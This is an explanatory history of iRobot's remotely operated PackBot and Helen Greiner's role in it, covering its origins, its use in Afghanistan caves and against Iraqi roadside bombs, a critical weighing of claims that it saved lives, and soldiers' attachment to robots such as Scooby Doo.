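# Helen Greiner on the iRobot PackBot and ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

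## From a laboratory robot to the caves of Afghanistan

The PackBot is a small tracked robot that iRobot, a Massachusetts company, developed for the US military around 2000. American troops took it to Afghanistan in 2002 and to Iraq in 2003. One soldier can carry it on his back. It works by remote control. A person at a distance steers it using its cameras and makes every decision of consequence. Soldiers mount different equipment, called payloads, on the same base for different jobs, such as a camera head for looking into caves, an arm for handling bombs, or a chemical sensor. In Iraq it became known for work on improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the homemade bombs that insurgents often hid at the roadside. Its operators there were mostly technicians in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military term for making bombs safe.

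Helen Greiner was born in London and grew up on Long Island. She earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at MIT in 1989 and a master's in computer science in 1990, the year she started iRobot with Colin Angle, a fellow student, and Rodney Brooks, an MIT professor. Angle became chief executive, and Greiner led the company's move into military work. Sources differ slightly on her titles. MIT MechE's *Alumni Spotlight* lists her as president until 2004 and chairman until 2008, which fits the title she gave Engadget in the summer of 2004, "Chairman and Cofounder". But NASA calls her president in an account of the PackBot that dates from 2004 or later, since it describes the rovers Spirit and Opportunity as already on Mars. NASA may have used an old title. She left iRobot in 2008 and founded CyPhy Works, a drone company.

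### Pebbles, ROAMS and the DARPA money

For most of its first decade iRobot was short of cash. Greiner told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, in 2006 that no venture capitalist would have funded the company at the start, and that the founders did not try to raise venture capital for eight years. When they did, almost every large firm turned them down. She recalled a time when the company had to ship a robot that day to pay its bills. The robot caught fire at three in the morning, and the founders laughed, went to Burger King and began rebuilding it the next day.

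In a 2018 article for The Atlantic, which also appeared in Defense One as *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon*, the journalist Caroline Lester described how the military first became interested in iRobot's work. Greiner, then in her late twenties, was giving a talk at a Boston technology company to find customers. She was demonstrating Pebbles, a bright-blue sheet-metal robot that could move around while sending video and sound to an operator across the room. A Special Forces operator in the audience who was fascinated by robots could not sit still, and told her that the machines had to go to the Air Force Academy. The military soon invited her to a training exercise with other robotics companies. Greiner said that iRobot did not then have the money to meet its payroll at the end of the year.

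iRobot's entry was a rebuilt Pebbles called ROAMS. Rosario Robert, the engineer who led the two-person project, gave it a better camera and a GPS receiver, raised the body off the ground and, the night before, painted camouflage on the frame by hand. She and Greiner drove to a parking lot an hour south of Denver, where at three in the morning some soldiers came out of the dark, picked up the robot and left with it. The task was to get a robot close to parked aircraft and send back a readable picture of a sign, while a soldier in the hills kept watch for intruders. The sign hung on mock nuclear missiles that a major had made out of foam pool noodles from Walmart.

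Robert had reason to be nervous, because ROAMS was what engineers called a "lab queen", a machine for controlled surroundings, but it coped with the bumpy field. It ran cool enough to escape thermal cameras, and it weighed under 30 pounds (14 kg) when most military robots weighed thousands of pounds. Lester does not date the exercise, but the summer of 1996 or 1997 fits the known details. The exercise took place on summer nights, Greiner turned thirty in December 1997, and the contract that followed some months later came before a further award in 1998.

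Afterwards the soldiers told the two women how to make something the military could use. Above all, they wanted a more rugged machine. "We're going to throw it off the back of a C-130," they said, referring to a transport plane.

The contract was worth almost $740,000, and roughly $1.2 million more followed in 1998. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, provided both sums. DARPA was looking for such machines. Behar (2002) writes in *The New Mobile Infantry* that the agency's Tactical Mobile Robots programme began in 1997, with ten contractors and $50 million over five years.

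Colin Angle tells the beginning differently in *Leave No Stone Unturned, Ideas for Innovations Are Everywhere* (Angle, 2013). He writes that DARPA approached iRobot in 1998 and asked several organisations for papers on a rugged robot that a soldier could carry, that could climb stairs and that would be useful in urban combat. iRobot sent a working robot with its paper, while the others sent only papers. The two versions are compatible, since a company that had already run ROAMS across a Colorado field would have had hardware to show. But Angle, who was writing advice on how to innovate, presents the contract as a reward for a habit of the company, whereas in Lester's version it depended on who happened to come to a talk.

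After ROAMS and before the PackBot, iRobot built a prototype called Urbie, short for urban robot, with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, two universities and DARPA funding. Urbie could survive being thrown through a window or falling from a balcony. *A portable, autonomous, urban reconnaissance robot* (Matthies, Xiong and colleagues, 2002) describes the chassis that the PackBot would inherit, with jointed tracks that could climb stairs and scramble over rubble.

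### Why a person steered it

Brooks's reputation, and much of iRobot's early thinking, rested on robots that needed no driver. Earlier robots usually built an internal map of their surroundings, planned a route across it and followed that route. This method failed when a robot met a pothole or a fence that the programmers had not foreseen. Brooks proposed to drop the map and let the robot react directly to the world.

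Suppose a robot has to find open doors without hitting anything. One subsystem only drives the wheels straight ahead. A second uses a sensor to detect nearby objects. When an object comes close, the second subsystem overrides the first and turns the robot aside until the way is clear. Neither subsystem has a map or any information about the other's task, yet the robot finds its way around a room and out of the door without a program written for crossing that room. Engineers call this arrangement a subsumption architecture, and Lester credits it for making Pebbles both simple and adept. In Route Fifty's *Tuning in to robot wisdom* (2006), Angle described the same approach as going as far as possible with rules of thumb and working out what needs a model only when those rules are not enough. Much of the software in the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, deals with getting the machine unstuck.

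A robot vacuum can clean a floor without identifying what it bumps into, but a soldier sends a robot into a cave to find out what is inside. A program that only keeps the robot off the walls cannot identify what is there, so somebody has to look at the picture and judge whether a line across the floor is a root or a tripwire. According to Behar, adding a sensor was easy, but writing software to interpret its readings and combine them with others was much harder. He gave the example of a robot that slows down on rough ground while other sensors register gunfire, and must either stay slow or speed away. A subsumption design needs a rule for which subsystem overrides which, and here the right rule depends on the situation.

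Lieutenant Colonel John Blitch, who ran the DARPA programme for three years, told Behar that complete autonomy was the final step in a series that had begun with simple radio control. In 2002 a typical robot from the programme still needed three or four handlers. Two years later Yamauchi's *PackBot*, a technical paper from iRobot, described an operator driving the machine by its video cameras, and treated navigation without a driver as a research project that would need a laser scanner and stereo vision on top of the standard equipment. As late as 2008, Joseph Dyer, a retired admiral who ran iRobot's military division, wrote in *Robots on the battlefield* that people steered every military robot then in the field, one operator to each machine. There was some autonomy in the laboratory, where Urbie could climb several flights of stairs by itself, using cameras and other sensors to find the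 steps and keep to the middle of them.

When Knowledge at Wharton asked Greiner whether a robot's mechanics or its programming was harder, she said the two were hard to separate and gave stairs as an example. A walking robot needs a very complex program to climb them, while the PackBot gets its tracks onto the first step and runs straight up. "Through intelligent mechanics we often make our programming tasks really easy," she said. iRobot had started with walking robots, on the theory that legs cope with more kinds of ground, but moved to wheels and tracks because motors were too weak for their weight. Her point is sound within limits, and it applies particularly well to a robot with a human operator, who can decide what to do at the top of the stairs without having to manage each step of the climb.

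### The machine

The Scout, the simplest and lightest PackBot, was the model that went to Afghanistan. According to NASA, it weighs just under 40 pounds (18 kg), is less than 8 inches (20 cm) high and has a top speed of 8.7 miles (14 km) per hour. It fits into a standard Army backpack. The robot runs on two tracks and has two tracked arms, called flippers, that can rotate through a full circle. The flippers lever the body onto steps and over rocks, and if the robot lands upside down, they turn it upright within seconds. It can climb a 60 percent grade and survive under two metres of water. Its fixed head holds several cameras, with optional thermal and infrared ones for night work.

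According to MIT Technology Review's *The Robots Are Coming*, from 2002, iRobot made the wheels inside the tracks of nylon, with curved spokes that absorb the shock of a fall. The onboard computer had a 700-megahertz Pentium III, a processor made for personal computers. Standard connectors for power and data let engineers add payloads quickly. Yamauchi reports that iRobot built one with three military sensors, for chemical weapons, hazardous gas and radiation, in six weeks. The EOD model weighs up to 53 pounds (24 kg) and has an arm that reaches about two metres.

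Published figures for the PackBot disagree, most widely on its toughness. MIT Technology Review credited a prototype with surviving a 10-metre drop onto concrete. Greiner told Engadget 20 feet, or about six metres, and Lester, in Defense One, gave 10 feet, or three metres, onto concrete. None of the three describes a test, so the lowest figure is the safest to use. MIT Technology Review counted seven payload bays, but Behar reports that iRobot's project manager, Tom Frost, said six. Reporters in Afghanistan gave the weight as 40 or 42 pounds. Reported lengths range from 65 centimetres to three feet (about 90 centimetres), perhaps because some people measured with the flippers out. Lester gives a range of almost a kilometre, though this meant little underground.

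### Afghanistan, summer 2002

The robots' first real search was at the World Trade Center. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Blitch, who had retired from the Army the day before, gathered a group with 17 robots, including PackBots. The robots worked in the rubble for 11 days and found seven bodies but, according to MIT Technology Review, no survivors.

Accounts differ on how the PackBot got from there to Afghanistan. *Small Ground Robots Effectiveness and Acquisition Strategy*, a Pentagon study that draws on a 2009 interview with Greiner, attributes the deployment directly to the robot's performance in New York. NASA credits General Jack Keane, the Army's vice chief of staff, who saw pictures of soldiers clearing caves with grappling hooks and wanted to know why, after so much spending on robots, they still worked as soldiers had in the Second World War. Dyer instead described the old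 method as tying a rope to the waist of a 19-year-old soldier and sending him in. But Dyer was promoting the robot, and the officer who led the robot team placed that practice in Vietnam.

That officer was Colonel Bruce Jette. The Defense Department put him in charge in May 2002, and he had the prototypes in Afghanistan by around the end of June. CTI, a contractor on the project, describes a two-month mission to test whether unfinished equipment could reach soldiers faster than usual, and says it led the Army to create a permanent office for this work, the Rapid Equipping Force. Frost, who went along as a civilian, later told UST Media that nobody had thoroughly tested the prototypes in the real world before.

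CBS News' *Robots Draw Rough Duty* follows one search in late July. Troops of the 82nd Airborne Division were working along a dry riverbed at Qiqay, about 20 miles southeast of Khost, with at least a dozen caves in a one-mile stretch. A PackBot named Hermes went first into many of them while an operator outside steered it with a joystick. The robot could test for traps by setting them off, since it weighed 42 pounds, enough to detonate a buried mine, and was tall enough to catch a tripwire at foot level. The operator relied on the cameras for anything higher. Hermes drove through two tunnels and came out at the far end. Soldiers then went in with measuring equipment to calculate how much explosive they needed to destroy each cave.

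A search went less smoothly at Narizah, near the Pakistani border, where a battalion of the 101st Airborne Division was looking for Saif Rahman Mansour, an al-Qaeda operative who turned out not to be there. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Afghanistan, a new robosoldier goes to war*, published on 31 July, describes soldiers lined up outside a mud-walled compound while a PackBot named Fester reversed, lurched towards an open doorway and hit a wooden beam. The villagers watching burst into giggles. Staff Sergeant John Petree, who had carried the robot in his rucksack, thought it could be lighter and said he would not care if it blew up in a cave.

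The number of robots that took part is uncertain. CBS News counted four, at $40,000 each: Hermes, Professor, Thing and Fester. The Christian Science Monitor also lists Fester and Thing, but adds Morticia, Wednesday and Pugsley, so the two reports give seven names in all. Behar had written in May that iRobot would deliver up to 15 PackBots to the Defense Department that summer, so seven is quite possible.

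The worst failure was in the radio link. The high metal content of some caves disrupted communications, and in deep caves the signal did not get through the walls. According to a later CBS News report, Frost stripped parts from old Soviet trucks at Bagram Air Base and built a chain of radio repeaters. Soldiers also sketched an extendable neck to raise the camera, an idea iRobot already had and now moved to the top of its list. Sometimes they wanted a bigger robot, such as the 80-pound (36 kg) one that iRobot's competitor Foster-Miller had sent for testing.

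Neither report from July 2002 describes a robot finding a mine, a booby trap or an enemy fighter. Hermes found empty caves, which was useful to the men who had to enter them next. But the case for the PackBot that summer rested on the opinions of its users, and the most enthusiastic of them was in charge of the project. Lieutenant Colonel Ron Rose, who led the search at Qiqay, called the robot a great addition to his team and said that it was "going to prove its worth".

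iRobot took the complaints back to its laboratory. In November 2003 four PackBots with the new chemical and radiation sensors went to Iraq, and each carried a spool of optical fibre, so that an operator could steer it down a cable with no radio signal at all.

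## A PackBot destroyed in Iraq, and the claim that robots save lives

On 8 April 2004 a bomb in Iraq destroyed PackBot No. 129, and the military sent the wreck back to iRobot for analysis. Engadget's interview with Greiner that summer ran with a photograph of the wreck, captioned "Killed In Action". She said most PackBots came back safely from bomb disposal, but when a bomb did destroy one, it was "better a robot than a soldier". She used the caption again in NDIA's *Partnering for Success*, her 2005 slides for a defence-industry audience.

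No. 129 was almost certainly the first PackBot lost in combat. On Monday 12 April, iRobot announced that the Pentagon had told it the previous week about a PackBot "destroyed in action", the first ever. A company release of 2 June, *New Office Serves as Hub for Government & Industrial Robotics Division* (2004), still counted only one loss. The blogger jjwiseman (2004) reposted the Reuters story about the announcement under its headline, *Firm cheers loss of robot in Iraq*. In the story, Colin Angle calls the loss a special moment because "a robot got blown up instead of a person". Angle made this argument publicly about four months before Greiner gave Engadget her shorter version.

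The company said the loss may well have saved a soldier's life, but it would not describe the blast. Osa Fitch, an executive in its military division, said the Pentagon feared insurgents would use the details against the robots. The secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a soldier would otherwise have been in the robot's place. On the same Monday, iRobot signed a contract worth an estimated $32 million to develop a smaller PackBot for the Army. Rojas (2004), in *The first robotic casualty of war?*, asked whether the PackBot was the first robot lost in war, not counting the Predator drones already lost.

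### How a bomb disposal mission worked

Major Stephen Mufuka, who managed the military's robot repair shop in Baghdad, said in *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* (Trevino, 2007) that before the robots came, a technician had to go up to a suspected bomb and look at it. Greiner told Knowledge at Wharton that the soldiers who did this wore bomb suits. The job could fall to the most experienced person present, whom the team would lose if something went wrong. "If it's not a robot out there, then it's the team chief," an airman said in the U.S. Air Force's *Robots, Airmen defuse unexploded ordnance*.

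Troops who found a device, or heard of one, typically called in an EOD team, which stopped at a distance and unloaded a robot. Each team had two robots, one of them a spare, and could work from several hundred yards away, according to Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh of the Marine Corps, who managed a joint robot repair facility and was interviewed during the war for AFCEA's *Robots Take the Heat*. Bogosh said that once insurgents saw how far from a bomb the teams stopped, they began to plant a second bomb at that distance.

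To start a PackBot, the operator opened a 30-pound (14 kg) metal case, screwed in two antennas and drove the robot forward by radio or optical fibre. Operators could learn the basics in a day and a half, according to *iRobot's PackBot on the front lines* (2006), a United Press International report. Master Sergeant Elizabeth Butler, an Air Force EOD technician from 2006 to 2011, worked out of a truck with two teammates, guns, body armour and a PackBot. She wore an eye patch that showed her the robot's video and steered with her thumbs on a controller much like a PlayStation's, Lester reported in Defense One.

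When the robot reached a bomb, the operator first inspected it by camera. According to Defense Review's *More iRobot Packbot Robotic Infantry Soldiers Headed to Afghanistan and Iraq* (2005), the EOD model's arm carried a gripper that could turn through a full circle and a zoom camera with its own lights. Bogosh said operators could use a claw to undo latches and open car doors, and some robots could untie bootlaces. Depending on the device, the operator could then use the gripper to aim and fire a disruptor, which typically shoots a jet of water into a bomb to tear its circuit apart before it can explode. More often, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*, the arm placed C4 on the device so that the team could destroy it from a distance.

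If all went well, the robot then drove back to the truck. The team might send it up to the bomb to be blown up too if nothing else worked. "Every robot we have is expendable," Bogosh said. Butler never lost a robot, which Lester calls rare among EOD technicians.

The procedure kept changing because insurgents kept changing their bombs. Ellen Purdy, who led the Defense Department's Joint Ground Robotics Enterprise during the two wars, called this a "counter-counter" contest. iRobot supplied PackBots that could snip a bomb's wires, so insurgents buried the wires. Purdy then asked the engineers for a robot that could dig, and technicians such as Butler had to learn the new equipment and go out again. In her view, the PackBot succeeded because iRobot adapted it quickly.

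Luis Viera, a Marine warrant officer at the Baghdad repair shop, told Trevino that insurgents would also lie in wait for a robot and shoot at it because they knew the robots worked. American troops used jammers to block the radio signals that set off many IEDs, but the jammers could also interfere with the link between a robot and its operator, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Robots Surge Onto the Battlefield*.

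### From postcards to "dozens" of lives

In 2004 Greiner told Engadget that the EOD model had gone on "thousands of bomb disposal missions" and that iRobot was proud of its "life saving function", but she gave no number of lives saved. The company's June release had mentioned only "dozens of reconnaissance missions". The two figures need not conflict, because searching a cave is a different job from disarming a bomb. In November, when the Smithsonian put a PackBot in an exhibition on American wars, iRobot (2004) counted both kinds of mission together and again claimed thousands.

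An Associated Press profile, which the Sun Journal printed and Boing Boing (2005) excerpted on 31 May, reported that the military had deployed 150 PackBots. iRobot was building about one a day and could not keep up with orders. Greiner said that perhaps the most rewarding part of her work was getting postcards from soldiers in Iraq who felt safer because of the robots. Such postcards are good evidence that soldiers trusted the robots, but a soldier can feel safer even if he can't tell whether he would have died without one.

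In early 2006, Greiner told Knowledge at Wharton that more than 300 PackBots were in Iraq and that the robots "have been credited with saving the lives of dozens of U.S. soldiers". She did not say who had credited them. Baseline reported that in June, at the Heritage Foundation, a think tank in Washington, she again said dozens, this time for Afghanistan and Iraq together, and put sales to the military at over 500. Years later, according to MIT MechE, she said the robots had saved many lives.

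Other people gave larger numbers, but these covered more than the PackBot. Bogosh said that "well over 100 people" were alive because of robots of all makes, though he admitted that an exact number was hard to calculate. The line under the article's headline changed his estimate to "hundreds". In 2012 the journalist Gregory Huang wrote in Xconomy's *PackBots, Roombas, and Now, Healthcare* that "a few thousand" seemed a reasonable estimate for the PackBot and iRobot's related models. He had just toured the company and gave no calculation. Purdy told Lester that anti-IED robots of all kinds had saved thousands of lives. Greiner, who gave the lowest figure, was selling the robots, and Bogosh and Purdy worked for the customer, so none of the three was disinterested.

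### How many PackBots there were

The totals for the robots themselves are counted in different ways. iRobot announced its 2,000th PackBot in October 2008 and its 3,000th in February 2010, according to Defense Industry Daily. In August 2011 the company said it had delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, but that total included every model and all military and civil defence customers worldwide. Joseph Dyer, then iRobot's chief operating officer, had given a similarly broad count of 3,500 machines with the American forces and those of 20 allied countries in Scientific American's *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* (2010). Lester's 2018 figure is more than 4,000 PackBots.

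Two biographical notes on Greiner give higher figures. In *The Pransky interview* (2015), Pransky credits her with deploying over 6,000 PackBots, and NDIA's *Helen Greiner* (2019) puts the number with the US armed forces at 6,000.

The higher total, 6,000, is believable if it includes iRobot's other models and its foreign and police customers. By 2012 the company also made a 30-pound robot, a five-pound one that soldiers could throw through a window, and another of more than 350 pounds, and people often called the whole family PackBots. The total is much less believable for the American forces alone. The Army bought more than 7,000 robots of all makes in over a decade, according to the U.S. Army's *How many robots does it take?*, and more than 2,200 Talons, the rival robot from Foster-Miller, saw combat, according to *Smarter Ground Robots Partnering with Soldiers* (2014). If most of those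 Talons were the Army's, that leaves fewer than 5,000 for the PackBot and every other make, though the other services also bought robots. iRobot would have delivered most of the 6,000 after Greiner left the company, since it had delivered only about 2,000 by the end of 2008.

The PackBot was one of several robots used in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2004 the Pentagon asked for 162 robots, more than any one company could build, so five companies shared the work. There were 1,800 robots by 2005 and more than 5,000 by October 2007, according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007). An estimate of the lives saved by "robots" therefore includes other companies' robots as well as Greiner's. In May 2007 Foster-Miller said that its Talons made up 75 percent of the bomb-damaged robots that military workshops in Iraq were rebuilding. That figure comes from a competitor, but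 it suggests that much of the credit belongs to robots other than the PackBot.

### Counting lives by counting wrecks

The most concrete number in the debate comes from a Defense Department official who received all the Navy's bomb-damaged anti-IED robots. He told Lester that he had counted over 260 between 1997 and 2012, and that each meant at least one fewer human casualty. Greiner reasons the same way in her remark about No. 129, where she takes the loss of a robot to mean that a soldier was spared.

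This rule has several problems. Casualties include the wounded, so preventing 260 casualties saves fewer than 260 lives. Teams sometimes blew up a robot on purpose, as Bogosh explained, and insurgents attacked robots because they were robots. Operators also exposed robots to risks they would not have taken themselves. Steve Roberson, a former Marine who later worked for the Talon's maker, told PBS that he lost five robots in a seven-month tour. Without robots, he would not have walked up to all five bombs, because the first might well have killed him.

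Invented percentages can show how much this matters. If bombs damaged 260 robots, the estimated number of lives saved would be 260 times the share of cases in which a person would otherwise have been at the bomb when it went off, times the chance that the blast would have killed that person.

| Person would have been there | Blast would have killed | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 260 |
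| 50% | 50% | 65 |
| 20% | 50% | 26 |

Small changes in assumptions about what soldiers would have done without a robot change the estimate of lives saved by a factor of ten. Nobody recorded what each team would have done instead. It might have sent a technician in a bomb suit, shot at the device from a distance or closed the road.

The rule gives absurd results when the count of wrecks is large. Foster-Miller said in 2007 that the workshops were repairing more than 400 bomb-damaged robots a week, and that troops were carrying out more than 30,000 counter-IED missions a year. Four hundred repairs a week is about 20,800 a year, or roughly two for every three missions. The company may have described an unusually bad period, or counted every kind of repair. But if each damaged robot had prevented a casualty, robots would have been preventing more than 20,000 casualties a year. Counting machines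 is also difficult because the workshops aimed to return a working robot within four hours, often built from the parts of several others, so bombs could damage the same robot many times.

Counting destroyed robots can also understate the benefit. Butler never lost a robot, so by the official's rule hers saved nobody. But each time her PackBot drove up to a bomb and came back, it made a trip that she or a teammate might otherwise have made on foot, at the risk of stepping on a buried trigger or being shot at by a sniper.

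### What the missions imply

Missions are a better starting point. The current generation of American ground robots carried out more than 125,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Tuttle (2017), in *Gaining Ground*. If robots saved 2,000 lives, the fewest that "thousands" can mean, then 1.6 percent of those missions would have ended in a death without a robot. If we assume, again only as an illustration, that a technician would have gone up to the bomb in half of them, about one approach in 31 would have been fatal.

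At the busiest point of her time in Iraq, Butler's team dealt with five or six bombs a day. If one approach in 31 were fatal, a technician who walked up to every bomb could expect to last about a week. An army losing technicians at that rate would soon blow up more bombs from a distance, keeping more roads closed in the meantime. Some of the robots' benefit may therefore have been open roads and faster convoys rather than lives saved. Purdy's estimate would require a lower death rate if the robots carried out more missions, and Foster-Miller claimed 50,000 missions for its Talons alone by September 2005. Purdy may also have been thinking of the infantry and drivers who would have met uncleared bombs. Her estimate is possible, but it requires either very high odds of death or a broad definition of who was saved.

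Greiner's claim of "dozens" of lives saved assumes much less. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007) reports that ground robots had responded to over 11,000 IED situations by October 2006, a few months after her talk at the Heritage Foundation. If PackBots handled a third of them, saving 36 lives would mean that about one in 100 of those situations would otherwise have killed someone, which is quite plausible for work on live bombs.

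### Evidence from outside the company

The official roadmap does not settle whether robots save lives. It names IEDs as the leading cause of coalition casualties in Iraq and, in a passage Sirak quoted in Defense Daily, says that ground robots were "saving countless lives". But it gives no number, and the department that wrote it was buying the robots.

Deaths of EOD technicians are a more reliable measure because their memorial in Florida lists the dead by name. Six died in 2008, according to *Six servicemen enshrined during 40th EOD Memorial Ceremony* (Teel, 2009). Air & Space Forces Magazine (2011) reported that fifteen died in 2010, and the magazine also reported that the next ceremony added 18 more names. Deaths therefore tripled in the years when iRobot's deliveries roughly doubled.

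This does not show that the robots failed, because there were also far more bombs. Roadside bomb incidents in Afghanistan rose from 2,677 in 2007 to about 10,500 in the first ten months of 2010, according to figures from the Pentagon's counter-IED office reported in Scientific American. Dyer said there were also too few EOD teams to go everywhere. The yearly totals also don't separate technicians who died while dealing with a bomb from those who died on the way to one. Butler survived three explosions, all while she was in her vehicle and not working on a device, so a robot in the back of the truck could not have protected her team. The last explosion injured both her teammates so badly that neither returned to active duty.

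Martin (2018) reported in *Memorial Ceremony Honors Fallen EOD Technicians* that by May 2018 the memorial held more than 130 names from the years since 11 September 2001. If robots saved 2,000 technicians, they prevented about 15 deaths for every one that happened. That seems too many, which is another reason to think that Purdy's figure of thousands includes other troops.

A fall in IED deaths would also have been hard to attribute to robots. In the same years, the military was using jammers and bringing in the heavily armoured trucks known as MRAPs. Better intelligence could also stop a bomb before anyone laid it. All of these could cut deaths without a robot. Defense Industry Daily notes that robots were making a difference well before MRAPs arrived in large numbers, which helps to separate the two in time but does not measure the effect of either. To isolate the robots' effect, one would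 need to compare similar bomb calls with and without a robot, and to know how dangerous each bomb was.

The technicians' own testimony is less precise, but it is hard to dismiss because they had no machine to sell. Magnuson reported in National Defense on a meeting where five EOD specialists back from Iraq told the manufacturers, sometimes bluntly, what they disliked about the robots. One of them, Bryan Bymer of the Navy, still said that the robots had "most definitely saved peoples lives".

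## The robot called Scooby Doo, and soldiers' attachment to their machines

Many technicians named their robots. The best-known of these in the Iraq war was a PackBot that its bomb disposal team called Scooby Doo, after the cartoon dog. The team marked the robot each time it dealt with a bomb, until a bomb destroyed it. A technician then took the remains to the military's robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad, and asked for Scooby Doo back.

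Ted Bogosh, who ran the shop, is the only named witness to this scene. His account appears in *Soldiers in Iraq emotionally attach to their bomb-disposal robots* (lexacat, 2007), a blog post that reprints a passage without naming its source, almost certainly Joel Garreau's article in The Washington Post that year. Bogosh recalled a technician walking in with a small box. The biggest piece in it was the robot's head, which held the video camera and measured about three inches by three by four (8 by 8 by 10 cm). Someone had painted the robot's "battle list" on the side. The technician was visibly upset and did not want a new robot.

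The story had already appeared in print in February 2006, when the United Press International report *iRobot's PackBot on the front lines* described an operator cradling the wreck like a wounded child and asking if the shop could fix it. The report gives no source for the scene, but it quotes two iRobot executives on other matters, so the company may well have supplied the story.

Colin Angle told the most widely quoted version at a technology conference a few months later, and the NZ Herald printed Reuters' report of it. He said the soldiers grieved for Scooby Doo, which had completed 35 successful missions, and that one of them told the repair technicians, "Please fix Scooby Doo because he saved my life." When someone asked if such a bond was normal, Angle called it "very rational", because the team had lost a contributing member and not just a piece of equipment. He had a commercial reason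 to like the story, because iRobot hoped to sell families a robot that would help care for children and the elderly, and wanted civilians to grow attached to it as the soldiers had to Scooby Doo.

Angle's figure of 35 does not match the tally of 19 written on one of Scooby Doo's parts. eWeek's *iRobot Takes Military Bots for a Test Drive* (2012), a slideshow of an event some years earlier, shows the list of 17 IEDs, one car bomb and one piece of unexploded ordnance. Northshore Magazine reported the same tally on the wreck in the lobby of iRobot's headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts. The list is better evidence than a number from a talk because the soldiers kept it themselves. Angle may have counted trips on which the robot found nothing, although Reuters describes all 35 as missions to defuse IEDs.

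eWeek adds that a bomb destroyed Scooby Doo on its 19th mission. Nineteen successes would put the loss on the 20th, unless the team counted the last bomb as a success because it had gone off, or the robot had dealt with two devices on one trip.

Scooby Doo was probably not No. 129, the PackBot lost on 8 April 2004. P. W. Singer photographed Scooby Doo's wreck at iRobot, and his caption in the *Images* for *Wired for War*, his book about military robots, calls it one of the very first robots "killed in action" in Iraq, which would fit No. 129. But Engadget's photograph of No. 129 carries no nickname, and none of these accounts of Scooby Doo gives a serial number or a date. The repair shop also seems to have opened too late. Trevino wrote in June 2007 that it had started three years earlier, which would be about two months after No. 129 was lost. "Three years" may be a round number, so the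 timing makes a match unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### Greiner on robots as characters

None of these versions comes from Greiner. She did not mention Scooby Doo to Engadget in 2004 or to Knowledge at Wharton in 2006, though she may have told the story in a talk that nobody wrote down. The closest source is eWeek's *Inside the Robot Lab* (2012), a picture tour of iRobot in which she shows off the arm of a larger robot. It includes a photograph of a PackBot that came back from Iraq with bomb damage and a set of tally marks. This could easily be Scooby Doo, but the caption, which eWeek wrote, does not name the robot.

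Greiner's own recorded remarks about soldiers' feelings are more restrained. At a panel in Washington, she said the PackBot was extremely popular with troops, who were constantly thinking up new uses for it, according to eWeek's *Robots Clean Floors—and Save Lives, Panel Says*. She told Knowledge at Wharton that people at iRobot were as thrilled by a happy customer's letter as by one from soldiers saying its robots had saved lives.

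She was happy to talk about fictional robots as characters. She saw *Star Wars* at 11 and was enthralled by R2-D2 because he was "more than a machine" and had a personality. Her brother then told her that there was an actor inside, which, she said, "burst my bubble a slight amount". In a 2013 TEDx talk quoted by My Hero, she said that R2-D2 had emotions too. She told Engadget that the robot in the film *I, Robot* was "a compelling character", but guessed that real robot servants of that kind were perhaps 100 years away.

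Greiner told Knowledge at Wharton why she thought people name real robots. Customers bought the Roomba as an appliance, but then watched it follow walls, steer around furniture, stop at stairs and make little noises. Only a pet had ever behaved like that in their homes, so they named it, though they wouldn't name a toaster. She had several named Roombas herself, including one called Arnold.

This explanation fits the PackBot less well, because an operator drives it, whereas a Roomba moves by itself. People also name things that don't act like animals. González (2022), in *Requiem for a War Robot*, points out that Melanesian islanders name their canoes and that bus drivers in India and Guatemala name their buses. Soldiers may have named their robots, as crews name boats, because they depended on them and spent long days with them.

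### Tears, medals and funerals

The story of Scooby Doo became sadder as people repeated it. In Bogosh's account, the technician was "visibly upset". By 2009, when Singer told it to the website LiveScience, the soldier had tears in his eyes, as the Oklahoma Gazette reported. Singer was probably not an independent source, because his caption about the soldier who "wanted Scooby Doo back" follows the 2007 article almost word for word. Gizmodo's *The Sad Story of a Real Life R2-D2*, which thanks four iRobot employees, gives the soldier and the repairman a longer conversation. It says that Scooby Doo had probably saved dozens of lives, as many as Greiner claimed in 2006 for all the PackBots in Iraq.

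The evidence for joke promotions and medals is better, and some of it comes from named soldiers. Sergeant Michael Maxson of the 737th Ordnance Company described a robot called Sgt. Talon in Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle*. His unit promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts", after the medal for wounded troops. Maxson said that Sgt. Talon once broke down on a mission and a bomb destroyed its replacement, and that it was as if Sgt. Talon had known.

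Funerals for robots are harder to trace. Lester wrote in Defense One that one group of soldiers "tried to hold a burial" for a robot, but gave no place, date, model or source. González gives the most detailed account of such a ceremony, for a robot called Boomer at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad. He describes an open grave, a bugler, a 21-gun salute, a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. Boomer was a MARCbot, not a PackBot. The MARCbot, made by Exponent, was a cheaper machine that weighed about 30 pounds (14 kg) and had a camera on a mast.

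The story of the Taji funeral appears to come from a Reddit post. Schroeder, writing in the Daily Dot, quotes a commenter who said that some infantrymen he had worked with gave a MARCbot the same two medals and a full burial with a 21-gun salute at Taji. González dates the medals to 2013, but American combat units had left Iraq by the end of 2011, so 2013 is more likely the year of the post. In 2009, Singer had already mentioned a military funeral for a robot, so at least one such ceremony probably took place. It is unknown whether anyone ever buried a PackBot.

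It is also hard to tell how serious these ceremonies were. Soldiers joke about death, and a Purple Heart for a robot can be a joke about the medal as well as a tribute. A Navy chief petty officer was both grateful and funny when he wrote to iRobot about a PackBot his team had lost. According to Singer in Wilson Quarterly's *Robots at War* (2009), he praised its bravery and added that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother".

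### What technicians told Julie Carpenter

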